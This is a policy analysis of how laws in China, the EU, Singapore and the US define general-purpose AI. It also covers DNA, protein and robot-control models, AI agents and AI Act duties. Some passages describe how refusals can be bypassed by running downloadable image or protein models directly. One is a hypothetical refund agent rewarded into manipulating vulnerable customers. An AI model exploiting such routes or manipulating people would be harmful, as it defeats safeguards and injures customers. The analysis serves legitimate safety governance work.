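China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) defines generative AI by its output. AGORA's archived English translation gives the definition as "models and relevant technologies that have the ability to generate content", such as text, images, audio or video. The definition has no condition about size, training method or range of tasks, so a small model that writes only product descriptions fits as well as the most advanced chatbot. A model that reads almost any kind of document but produces only a risk score probably doesn't fit.

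The rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A company or university that develops a model but does not offer it to the public is exempt, whereas the EU's rules can cover a model that a company uses only internally.

Most of the duties concern generated content. Providers are responsible for it as producers of online information, and they must label generated images and video. When they discover illegal content, they must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report it to the authorities. Some duties apply before any content is generated, such as using training data from lawful sources and taking steps against discrimination when designing algorithms and choosing data.

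China also has an upper tier, but it depends on influence rather than capability. Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The April 2023 draft had required an assessment before any generative AI service was offered to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The narrower final rule could still cover a popular chatbot built on a fairly weak model, while exempting a much stronger model that only a company's own engineers use.

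A definition by output leaves out much of what AI systems do, so China also regulates particular kinds of product. Its rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022 and those for synthetic media in January 2023, before the generative AI rules that August. These early rules gave only limited guidance on AI agents and human-like services, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes new measures for services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The measures include protections against addiction and extra safeguards for children and elderly users.

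This approach allows each rule to fit the product. Safeguards against emotional dependence make sense for an AI companion but very little sense for a program that writes code. The disadvantage is that a new kind of product may be in wide use before anyone writes rules for it. China still relies heavily on rules for particular outputs and sectors. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this year's stricter enforcement to labelling requirements and new sector-specific rules.

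Chinese experts sometimes define AI differently. Chinese researchers and a colleague from Cambridge co-led a World Internet Conference report that defines frontier AI by capability, and its definition also covers models that lead in a specialised field. Under that definition, a model can be dangerous enough to matter even if it is not general, whatever kind of output it produces.

Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI defines its scope by output alone, and is the clearest example of this approach in the study by Schwab and colleagues. They point out that it excludes a general model that generates no content but includes a small generative tool. The framework is voluntary, so a misclassified company faces no penalty. A binding law with the same wording would place duties on the small tool's developer and none on the general model's developer.

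Output is a sensible basis for a law when the harm lies in the content itself. A Brazilian electoral resolution of 2026 applies to people who distribute synthetic campaign material, and it makes no difference to voters whether a general or a narrow model produced a fake video. Output is much less useful for deciding which models need safety testing, because a recipe and a set of instructions for growing a pathogen are both text.

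### The case against regulating by generality

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that it is usually a mistake to regulate general models as such, as the EU does. A government might copy the EU if defining the class by description is too vague and defining it by output misses the point. The paper treats the difference between general-purpose and task-specific AI as real and important, but argues that generality makes a model a poor target for regulation.

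Their argument starts with task-specific systems. Programs that screen job applicants, score borrowers and select tenants are technically different, but they all help someone make a decision about a person, so they raise similar worries about discrimination, transparency and the right to an explanation. A legislature can write one set of rules for all of them, as Colorado did in 2024.

GPAI models have no such common function. The same model can help select job applicants, where the worry is discrimination, or write children's stories, where the worry is unsuitable content. It can also draft legal documents, which risks leaking confidential information, and produce computer code, which may have security flaws. A rule that applies to the model in all these uses has to leave out the details that make each of them risky. It can rely only on technical properties, such as the model's size or training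 compute, which are poor guides to most of these harms.

General models are also harder to test. An evaluator can check a credit-scoring program against records of who repaid their loans, but a general model has no single correct outcome to compare it with, and its behaviour depends on how customers adapt it. Wang and colleagues therefore criticise California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm. They argue that such an assessment can miss harms that arise from how an organisation uses the model.

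Wang and colleagues also warn that developers will design their systems to fall outside a technical definition. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, in which scientists alter a plant's genes directly. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce similar commercial traits. Wang and colleagues note that the resulting crops may be as risky as the regulated ones, or riskier.

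Ignoring the distinction does not work either. A New Mexico bill covered generative AI but required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind its outputs. A lender can list the factors in a credit model, such as income and past defaults, but it is unclear what a developer would list for a chatbot trained on trillions of words.

Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and consequences, and strengthening other barriers to harm. A would-be bioterrorist still needs biological materials and a laboratory, so screening orders for dangerous material can help whichever model the person consulted. They would accept rules based on a model's technical properties only as a last resort, when three conditions hold: rules on use would be impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the harms.

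### Hazards that no single use reveals

Schwab and colleagues give the main reason for regulating the model anyway. Some dangerous capabilities arise during training, and every product built on the model inherits them. Nobody can see these capabilities by looking at only one of the model's many uses.

Suppose three companies build a recipe app, a tutoring service and a customer-support tool on the same language model. None of them has a reason to check whether the model can help someone grow a pathogen, and few such companies would have the expertise. The developer can test for this once, before any of the products exists. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. A model's training data and safety tuning determine whether it can generate them, but the images may appear wherever people use the model.

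"Inherit" is a little too strong. A company building on a model can add a filter that blocks a dangerous answer, or fine-tune the model in a way that removes its safeguards, so the original developer's test doesn't show how every product will behave. The test still gives later companies information they would otherwise lack.

Rules on use also tend to take effect late, because a regulator can test for a capability before release but can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody breaks it. Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. The researchers excluded military and national security rules and general criminal laws that never mention AI, so the actual gap in the law is smaller. But such laws mostly punish the person who misuses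 a model, and do not require its developer to find out beforehand what it can do.

Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They name catastrophic harm, including AI-assisted biological weapons, as a case that can justify rules aimed at the technology. The remaining disagreement is about how many hazards belong in that category, which depends largely on how much context matters. Instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous in almost any app, but bias in hiring depends on the employer, the applicants and how the employer uses the model's advice, so testing the model alone reveals little about it.

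Generality is a good reason to give the developer some duties, because companies further down the supply chain cannot be expected to find every hazard in a general model. But the developer cannot tell from generality alone what to look for. A law that requires tests for named dangers, such as help with biological weapons, avoids much of the shallowness that Wang and colleagues complain about. The same tests would also make sense for a specialised model with the same dangerous ability.

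### A new name for the same class

A US executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, which may not exist yet. In federal usage, the term now covers all AI, including narrow programs. A simple program that sorts an agency's mail still meets the legal definition of AI if it did before the order, and the agency is supposed to call it Super Intelligence. The order therefore doesn't change any company's duties, but readers who rely on the name could badly misjudge what a federal document is about.

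It also complicates comparative research. Schwab and colleagues found their instruments by searching for a fixed set of terms, such as "generative AI" and "foundation model". Anyone who repeats the search for the United States will have to add "Super Intelligence" to the list and read each document's definitions to see whether it covers frontier models, GPAI in general or any software that counts as AI.

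## Whether text, image, robotics and biology models belong in one class

Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA, counts as general-purpose AI in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* but almost certainly fails the European Commission's indicative criterion. The report lists six types of general-purpose AI, including robotics systems and models of biological molecules. The Commission's criterion covers only models that generate language, or images or video from text, mainly because the Commission regards language as by far the most versatile kind of output.

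| Type of GPAI in the report | Some of its examples | Does the output meet the EU criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Language systems | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes |
| Image generators | DALL-E 3, Midjourney v7 | Yes, if they work from text |
| Video generators | Sora, Veo 3 | Yes, if they work from text |
| Robotics and navigation systems | Gemini Robotics, OpenVLA | Not if they produce only robot actions |
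| Predictors of biomolecular structures | AlphaFold 3, Evo 2 | No |
| AI agents | Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent | Usually, through the language model inside |

The comparison in the last column follows from the wording of the criterion, and neither body has published it. The two lists match for most commercial products but differ on robotics and biology models, where a mistake could injure someone or help to create a pathogen.

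### Evo 2 and AlphaFold 3

DNA is a chain of four chemical units called bases, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. According to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and its training data contained more than 9.3 trillion base pairs from over 128,000 genomes. The earlier Evo model processes DNA one base at a time. If Evo 2 does the same and saw each base about once, each base is one token, and the standard formula gives its training compute:

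6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Evo 2's estimated training compute is about 22 times the EU's threshold for a GPAI model, so Evo 2 would exceed it even if the estimate were ten times too high.

A model that generates DNA sequences fails the Commission's output criterion. The Commission included text because of what models can do with language, and a DNA sequence is not language in that sense. A lawyer could try to argue that a string of As, Cs, Gs and Ts is text, since the Commission counts computer code as text.

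Evo 2 could still qualify under the exception for unusually general models. Studies of the earlier Evo suggest which tasks might count. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, researchers gave Evo the beginnings of well-known microbial genes and had it write the rest. *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* adds that Evo can classify existing sequences as well as generate new ones, and can design both genes and the stretches of DNA that control them.

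A biologist might count these as four or five tasks, while someone else might say that Evo only models DNA. Gipiškis and colleagues would probably count Evo 2 as general-purpose, because they let a model be general within a single field. The European Commission's closest worked example, a narrow model of weather or physical systems, suggests the opposite. On balance, a developer could reasonably treat Evo 2 as outside the EU class.

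AlphaFold 3 is a weaker candidate. It predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, so it fails the output condition regardless of its training compute. Bengio and colleagues include models of this kind because scientists can adapt them to tasks such as predicting which proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind, and designing cyclic peptides (short chains of amino acids joined in a ring).

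Some of these are the same task put to different uses. A thermometer is useful in kitchens, hospitals and greenhouses, but it only measures temperature. Similarly, a scientist can use one predicted structure to answer several questions. Designing a new peptide is more clearly a separate task, but it requires researchers to build a design procedure around the structure predictor. AlphaFold 3 therefore qualifies as general only if adaptations by other people are included, but the AI Act's definition concerns what the model itself can competently do.

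### Robots and self-driving cars

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda written after a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition and says that it includes models that work with robotic actions. The agenda excludes self-driving cars as narrow systems.

A count of tasks doesn't clearly support excluding self-driving cars from general-purpose AI, though most people would probably exclude them. A self-driving car has to read signs, predict what pedestrians will do, merge into traffic and park. Someone who counts finely could find dozens of tasks in driving. Bengio and colleagues include "navigation systems" in their robotics category without explaining how much a system must do besides navigate.

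A better reason is that nobody can give the car a new kind of job. A passenger can choose the destination but can't tell the car to load a dishwasher. Burden and colleagues' framework for the EU applies a similar filter, first excluding any model that cannot receive instructions for flexible tasks. This filter would exclude AlphaFold 3 because it always returns a structure, whatever molecule a scientist enters. It might admit Evo 2, since a user can get very different results by changing the DNA in the prompt. It would also admit a robot controller that follows instructions such as "put the cup in the sink", then "wipe the table".

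Distinguishing between models and systems also helps with classification. If a carmaker builds its driving software on a model that can also discuss history and write code, the model is general-purpose, but the car is still a narrow product.

### What the models have in common

One argument for a single class is that developers build these models in much the same way. Biohub, a research organisation, describes its protein model ESMC as a language model and trained it on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. The hypothesis behind ESMC is that by learning to predict sequences from all of life, a model will also learn how proteins fold and interact.

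OpenAI found another similarity when it built GPT-4b micro, a model for designing proteins. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that larger versions trained on more data improved predictably, as language models do, so OpenAI could experiment on small versions, using less compute, before training the final one. It also warns that higher scores on computer-based protein tests may not mean a model is more useful in a laboratory.

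Shared methods matter to regulators in practice because training compute means roughly the same thing for a DNA model as for a chatbot, and an inspector who can audit one training run could probably audit the other. But developers also use neural networks to play chess and forecast the weather, so a class defined only by shared methods would include nearly all modern AI.

A stronger argument is that the types overlap in actual products. Google's Gemini family appears in three of the six categories in Bengio and colleagues' list: Gemini 3 Pro is a language system, Gemini 2.5 Flash an image generator and Gemini Robotics a robotics system. A law with a separate class for each type would need a rule for models that belong to several. Fine-tuning can also make the types harder to separate. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* describes a reasoning model tailored by OpenAI to biology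 and drug discovery, which can use more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. It is a language model under the EU criterion, but its customers would probably call it a biology model.

### Language models that design proteins

General-purpose language models can now help design proteins, so the claim that they only discuss biology no longer justifies putting them in a separate class from specialised biology models. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published laboratory results for proteins that its general-purpose GPT-6 models had helped to design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* says that the models work by reasoning and writing code.

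In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein. For one target, the model proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would allow that fit. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each of the five, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report.

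In the second experiment, GPT-6 models redesigned parts of existing proteins. They changed the binding loops of six nanobodies (small relatives of antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound. They also redesigned parts of five therapeutic antibodies, and 179 of 272 fragments (66%) still bound. The models started from molecules that already worked, so these higher rates are not evidence of greater skill.

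Specialised models still seem better at designing binders from scratch. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a protein design model, reported a success rate of 19%. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports rates of 36% to 88% for Biohub's small binders. The teams used different targets, and targets vary widely in difficulty, so these figures cannot rank the models precisely. On MotifBench, a computer-based test of designing proteins around a required feature, OpenAI's newest internal model met both standards with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

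Anthropic took a different approach in August, when Claude chose, installed and ran protein design models that other researchers had published (Vonk, 2026, *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*). Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets, and Claude found a working binder for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements.

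OpenAI's result means that a general model can now do part of a specialist's job itself, so a regulator that ignores biology when it tests language models will miss that ability. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the ability came from combining models. Claude could not have made the designs without the specialised models, and it supplied the expertise needed to run them. A regulator that covered only language models would have no information from the developers of the specialised models.

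### Language models that control robots

Robotics has changed even faster. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm in September and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The results were very good after five attempts. OpenAI had released Astra mainly for coding and computer work, but its skill at making three-dimensional models led people to wonder whether it could control a robot.

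In November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published a more systematic test, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks were household and light industrial ones, such as playing a tune on a toy piano, watering plants and fitting a part onto a cart. For each task, the model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new scene with a different room, lighting and layout.

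| Model | Full successes out of 100 | Score with partial credit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect on the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, but no model did well at loading the dishwasher or the washing machine. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

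Simulations leave out details such as worn joints and slippery cups, so results from real machines matter more. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by XDOF, a robotics company, in which models controlled a real two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier valid attempts.

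Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now hold the top two places in an index of robot control, ahead of every model designed specifically for robotics. It adds that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

This makes the EU's output condition look odd. A language model in the Artificial Analysis test moves a robot arm by writing code, so its output is text and it easily meets the condition. A dedicated controller that outputs only joint movements does not, even if it has the same training compute and can do the same chores. The Commission could include the controller through the exception for unusually general models, but somebody would first have to show how many tasks it can do.

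### Different dangers, different tests

The argument for classifying these models separately starts with their risks. A typical safety test for a text model consists of written requests, and evaluators check whether the answers would help someone do harm. Evaluators can learn little from such a test about a model that generates images, controls a robot or designs DNA.

| Kind of model | A typical danger | What evaluators have to examine | Safeguards that fit |
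|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Instructions for an attack | Whether the written answers would help | Refusals; filters on requests and answers |
| Image | Sexual images of children, or of real people without consent | The pictures, and whether fine-tuning restores a removed ability | Filtering the training images; watermarks |
| Robot | Injury, often by accident | Movement near people, first in simulation and then on hardware | Limits on speed and force; an emergency stop |
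| DNA or protein | Design of a toxin or pathogen | Whether the designs would work | Leaving dangerous sequences out of training; screening DNA orders |

Casper and Mindermann's research priorities differ in a similar way. They consider the science of preventing image-based abuse "comparatively mature" and say the main obstacles are getting companies to adopt common standards and making safeguards hard to remove. For biological weapons, they want more basic research, including studies of how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. A funder who treated the two as one problem would probably spend too much on new methods for images and too little on getting developers to use existing ones.

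Biology also shows how much the tests can differ. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of an OpenAI language model for abilities that someone could misuse. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters so that the evaluators could measure the model's own abilities. The model scored higher than any they had tested before on three of their four knowledge benchmarks. It also did well at practical work, such as carrying out protein-design procedures and reproducing published biological AI tools.

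Evo 2 takes DNA as input, so evaluators could not ask it the knowledge questions. They would have to examine the sequences it generates, and the only way to prove conclusively that a dangerous sequence works is to make it. Evaluators would therefore have to use harmless stand-ins and infer whether dangerous sequences would work, which makes the result less certain than a score on a written exam.

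Existing robot tests measure success much more than safety. In one Artificial Analysis task, a robot pours water through a coffee dripper and succeeds if at least 150 ml goes through and it spills no more than 5%. A safety test would also need to record where the spilled water went and whether anyone's hand was there. XDOF's staff record collisions and failed grasps, which is closer to what a safety inspector would want.

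The models also differ in whom they put at risk and who could misuse them. A chatbot's users mostly choose to use it, but a robot can hurt passers-by who made no such choice. Few people without training could do much with a DNA model, so the main worry is misuse by experts or by people with a language model to guide them.

These are good reasons to have different tests, but they don't require different classes of model. GPT-6.2 Astra can answer questions and control a robot, and the closely related GPT-6.2 can design parts of proteins. Each belongs in more than one row of the table. A regulator that sorted models by type and gave each type its own test would examine such models only as text generators. It would do better to keep one class and choose tests according to what each model can do, including with tools that anyone can download.

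### Whether safety training carries over

Testing would take less work if a model that had learned to refuse harmful requests in writing also refused them in every other form. How likely this is depends on whether the same model handles both the request and the result.

Suppose a language model controls a robot. If someone types "hit the man by the door", the request resembles text the model saw in training, so there is a fair chance that its refusal training will apply. If someone types "slide the kettle to the edge of the table", the sentence is harmless, and only the camera image shows the danger, a child sitting underneath. If the model learned to refuse based on the wording of requests, nothing in this one would make it stop. It has to recognise the danger in the image and connect it to the movement it is about to make.

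Image generation often involves two models. A chatbot may read users' requests, refuse the harmful ones and pass the rest to a separate image generator. The chatbot's training then affects only requests that go through the chatbot. Anyone who can download the image generator can send it the refused requests directly. The same applies to Anthropic's protein experiment. Claude might refuse to design a toxin, but anyone who knows how to use the published design models can run them.

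The biology models Evo 2 and AlphaFold 3 don't converse, so their developers can't train them to decline a request in words and have to rely on other measures, such as choosing what goes into the training data.

Even for text, researchers do not assume that safety results in one language hold in another. Casper and Mindermann list safety tests across many languages among the work still to be done. Results in English may not hold in Finnish, so developers should be cautious about assuming that they hold for a robot arm.

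A developer can test fairly simply whether its model's safety training on text carries over to other forms. It could write several hundred harmful requests and present each one in four ways: typed, spoken, written on a sign in a photograph, and as a job for a simulated robot. Testing only typed requests would not show how the model handles the other three forms. The developer would add harmless requests in the same four forms, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise look safe. If the refusal rates were similar before any safety training on speech, images or robots, the text training would account for most of the refusals. If the rate fell from 95% for typed requests to 60% for signs, the developer would know where to train next.

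The experiment would still not cover the kettle example, because each of its requests is harmful as worded. It cannot measure how a model behaves when the harm comes from the surroundings. Testing a robot for that requires a separate set of scenes.

### What membership would change for a biology model

If the Commission decided that Evo 2 was a GPAI model, the basic duties would include a copyright policy, which seems of little use for a collection of genomes. None of the other basic duties would require anyone to check whether the model could help design a pathogen.

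Only the systemic-risk tier requires such tests, and Evo 2 used about a fifth of the compute at which that tier starts. The Commission could still designate Evo 2 as a systemic-risk model, but only if it were a GPAI model, so the main effect of including it in the class would be to make designation possible. One criterion for designation, the number of business users in the EU, suits biology poorly, because a DNA model could be dangerous with very few users.

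American state law is no more likely to cover such a model. Training Evo 2 took about 1/45 of the 10²⁶ operations that California and New York set as their threshold.

Evo 2's training compute is well above the separate threshold for biological models in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked a month before researchers announced Evo 2. A separate threshold has the usual weaknesses of compute thresholds, but regulators can apply it without deciding whether a DNA model is general.

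## Whether AI agents belong in the same class

An AI agent is usually a system with a GPAI model inside it. The model mostly produces text, and the scaffolding turns some of that text into actions. Suppose a customer asks an online shop's agent for her money back:

1. The scaffolding sends the model her message, the refund policy and a list of tools it may ask for.
2. The model replies with a request to look up her order.
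3. The scaffolding runs the search and sends back the result.
4. The model asks for a refund of €40, and the scaffolding checks this against a limit before paying.

A longer task repeats the cycle of request and result, sometimes hundreds of times. Memory is typically a file or database that the scaffolding feeds back to the model. Permissions determine which accounts, files and tools the agent can reach. A company could give the agent access to its bank account without changing the model. That would probably matter more for safety than replacing the model with a slightly better one.

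The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists agents as a type of GPAI alongside language, image and robotics systems. This is a little awkward because the other types differ from one another in what they produce, whereas an agent differs in how its developer assembled it. Claude Code, for example, is an agent, but the model inside it also makes it a language system.

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the view that the Act's rules for models and for systems both apply to agents, which are not a separate legal category. An agent typically contains at least one GPAI model, and it is an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The Commission writes "typically" because people use the word "agent" for different things, and it describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

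### What counts as an agent

The AI Act does not define an agent. The European Commission sees broad agreement only that an agent takes in information from its environment and acts on it in ways that may affect that environment. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The broadest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. One of the narrowest, by Masterman and colleagues in 2024, covers only programs that run on a language model and can plan and act over several rounds.

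Casper and Mindermann use a more demanding definition in the glossary of the Singapore Consensus. By their definition, an agent makes plans to achieve goals, adapts as it works through several steps with uncertain outcomes, and interacts with its environment, for example by creating files or delegating tasks to other agents. It does this with little or no human oversight.

These definitions give different answers for quite ordinary machines:

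| Definition | Thermostat | Self-driving taxi | Coding assistant that needs approval for every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Masterman and colleagues | Not an agent | Not an agent, unless a language model drives it | Agent |
| Casper and Mindermann | Not an agent | Agent | Probably not an agent |

The coding assistant shows the problem with including human oversight in the definition. Many such assistants have a setting that lets the user turn off the approval step, and under the Singapore definition, changing it could make the same program an agent.

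*Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025), published by The Future Society, defines an agent technically as a GPAI model with added scaffolding, and operationally by its autonomy and its ability to interact with the world. The technical definition suits the Act because it separates the model, which the rules for GPAI models cover, from the system built on it, which the rules for systems cover. It leaves out agents that have no general model inside, such as a program that trades shares using a narrow model, but those still count as AI systems under the Act.

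### Article 3(66)

The AI Act defines both general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and GPAI *systems*. Under Article 3(66), published in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a GPAI system must be based on a GPAI model and be able to serve many purposes, both when people use it directly and when developers build it into other AI systems.

An agent that meets only the first condition, having a general model, is not a GPAI system. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 100* likewise treats a system as GPAI only if the GPAI model within it enables it to serve a variety of purposes. ChatGPT clearly meets this test, but a program that uses the same model only to translate menus does not.

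Read literally, the article requires a system to be useful both directly and as a part of other systems, while the recital treats these as alternatives. If a company sold a very capable office agent as an app that no other software could connect to, the app would satisfy the recital but not a literal reading of the article. A court would probably prefer the recital's reading, since blocking connections to other software does not seem to make an agent less general.

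The label "GPAI system" has much less legal effect than "GPAI model", because the Act has a chapter of duties for providers of GPAI models but no equivalent chapter for GPAI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most of the Act's substantive duties for systems apply only to those in the high-risk class. A system can enter that class as a safety component of a regulated product, or because its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A system's generality matters mainly because it makes the intended use harder to determine.

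### An agent that only issues refunds

Suppose a software firm builds a refund agent on another company's GPAI model and sells it to a shop. The model's developer is the provider of a GPAI model and has the documentation and copyright duties of that role. The software firm is the provider of an AI system. The shop is a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. If the shop instead builds the agent for its own use, it is both provider and deployer.

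Issuing refunds is a single purpose, so the agent is probably not a GPAI system, though the answer may depend on how the firm has restricted it. If the only restriction is an instruction to talk about refunds, customers may be able to get the agent to write essays or code, much as AI Dungeon players put GPT-3 to other uses. Article 3(66) refers to a system's capability, so someone could argue that the agent is a general-purpose system with a narrow job. That argument is much weaker if the software rejects every request unrelated to an order. Neither the article nor the recital specifies how firm a restriction has to be.

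The agent is also unlikely to be high-risk, because refunds are not among the listed areas. But it has to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. This rule took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). When the European Commission (2026) published guidelines on transparency, it named AI agents alongside chatbots. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation also applies. A shop that rewarded its agent for talking people out of refunds could come close to breaking this ban if the agent learned to exploit elderly or confused customers and caused them significant harm.

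The shop also has other laws to consider. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists eight further areas of EU legislation that may apply to providers of agents at the same time, including data protection, cybersecurity and product liability. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, published by the industry body AAIF, also uses a refund agent as its example. It advises companies to prepare for questions about which model ran, what data it used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it. Keeping records that answer these questions is sensible for any system that spends money, whether or not the AI Act requires it.

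If the shop starts using the agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments, it is scoring people's credit, which is a high-risk use. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in this way becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The software firm stops being the provider of that system, but it must give the shop technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing.

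### A general computer-use agent

A computer-use agent looks at the screen, moves the pointer and types, so in principle it can do most of what an office worker does at a desk. This makes it a GPAI system under almost any definition. It is harder to say whether it is also high-risk, because the same agent can book a train or sort job applications.

For some time it was unclear whether a provider could avoid the high-risk class simply by describing its agent as an office assistant. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose that a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. This applies particularly when such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service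 would not be enough if the provider's advertising shows the agent screening job candidates.

Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this as "much-needed clarity". It would also put many general agents in the high-risk class by default, with the full duties for the listed uses applying from 2 December 2027. The guidelines are still a draft, and the final version will not be binding either.

Most providers will presumably exclude the high-risk uses. The draft allows this if the exclusion is clear and appears in all of the provider's materials. *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), written by a law firm, notes that foreseeable misuse does not by itself count as part of a system's intended purpose. So the agent could stay outside the class even if the provider has good reason to expect some customers to use it on job applications anyway.

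A small employer that ignores the exclusion and screens applicants with the agent has arguably changed its intended purpose, which would make the employer the provider of a high-risk system. Normally the original provider would have to cooperate by supplying documents and technical access. But the amended Article 25 removes that duty when the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The employer would then have to show that the agent met the requirements without any right to the information needed to do so.

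This may be a fair result for someone who ignored a clear warning, but it does little to help the applicants. It is also uncertain whether using an agent for a forbidden purpose, without altering the agent, counts as modifying its intended purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that should explain when a customer becomes a provider.

### An agent with models from two providers

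Suppose a recruitment firm builds an agent that reads CVs with one company's model and ranks the candidates with another's. Both models are GPAI, and each developer is responsible for documenting its own. The firm is the provider of the system because it combined the models into a product. The system is high-risk because it ranks candidates. An employer that uses the agent is the deployer and must follow the instructions and assign people to oversee it.

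Arguing that the CV reader is a separate, harmless tool would not help the firm. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one when each system's output influences the decision, and give the example of agents that supply data to a decision-making system.

Because the system is high-risk, the recruitment firm must have a written agreement with each supplier about the information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contracts for some of these agreements. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but in the European Commission's text of Article 25, the exemption doesn't cover GPAI models. A firm that downloads an open GPAI model therefore seems to need a written agreement with its developer, even though the developer may not know the firm is using it.

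It is less clear who has to prevent a failure that neither model would cause alone. For example, the first model might shorten a CV and leave out the explanation for a two-year career break, and the second might then rank the candidate lower because of the unexplained gap. Each output is defensible on its own. The recruitment firm is responsible for the system, but neither developer had any reason to test its model with the other.

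The EU's GPAI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems as possible sources of risk. Gardhouse and Oueslati object in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the Code gives no guidance on how to reduce risks that arise only when systems interact, or on whether model providers are responsible for them.

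In the recruitment example, at least one firm chose both models. But two agents can also interact without anyone having combined them, as when a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, treats interactions between agents from different providers or organisations as a separate problem from the many products that coordinate several agents under one company's control. Under the Act, each agent has a provider and a deployer, but the negotiation itself has no provider. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) argues more broadly that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act.

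| | Refund agent | Computer-use agent | Recruitment agent with two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI system? | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| High-risk? | Probably not | Yes under the draft guidelines, unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses | Yes |
| Model developer's duties | Documents the model and informs the software firm | The same, often within one company | Each developer documents its model and agrees in writing what help to give |
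| Agent provider's duties | Makes sure customers know it is AI; avoids harmful manipulation | The same, plus high-risk duties if they apply | High-risk duties for the whole agent |
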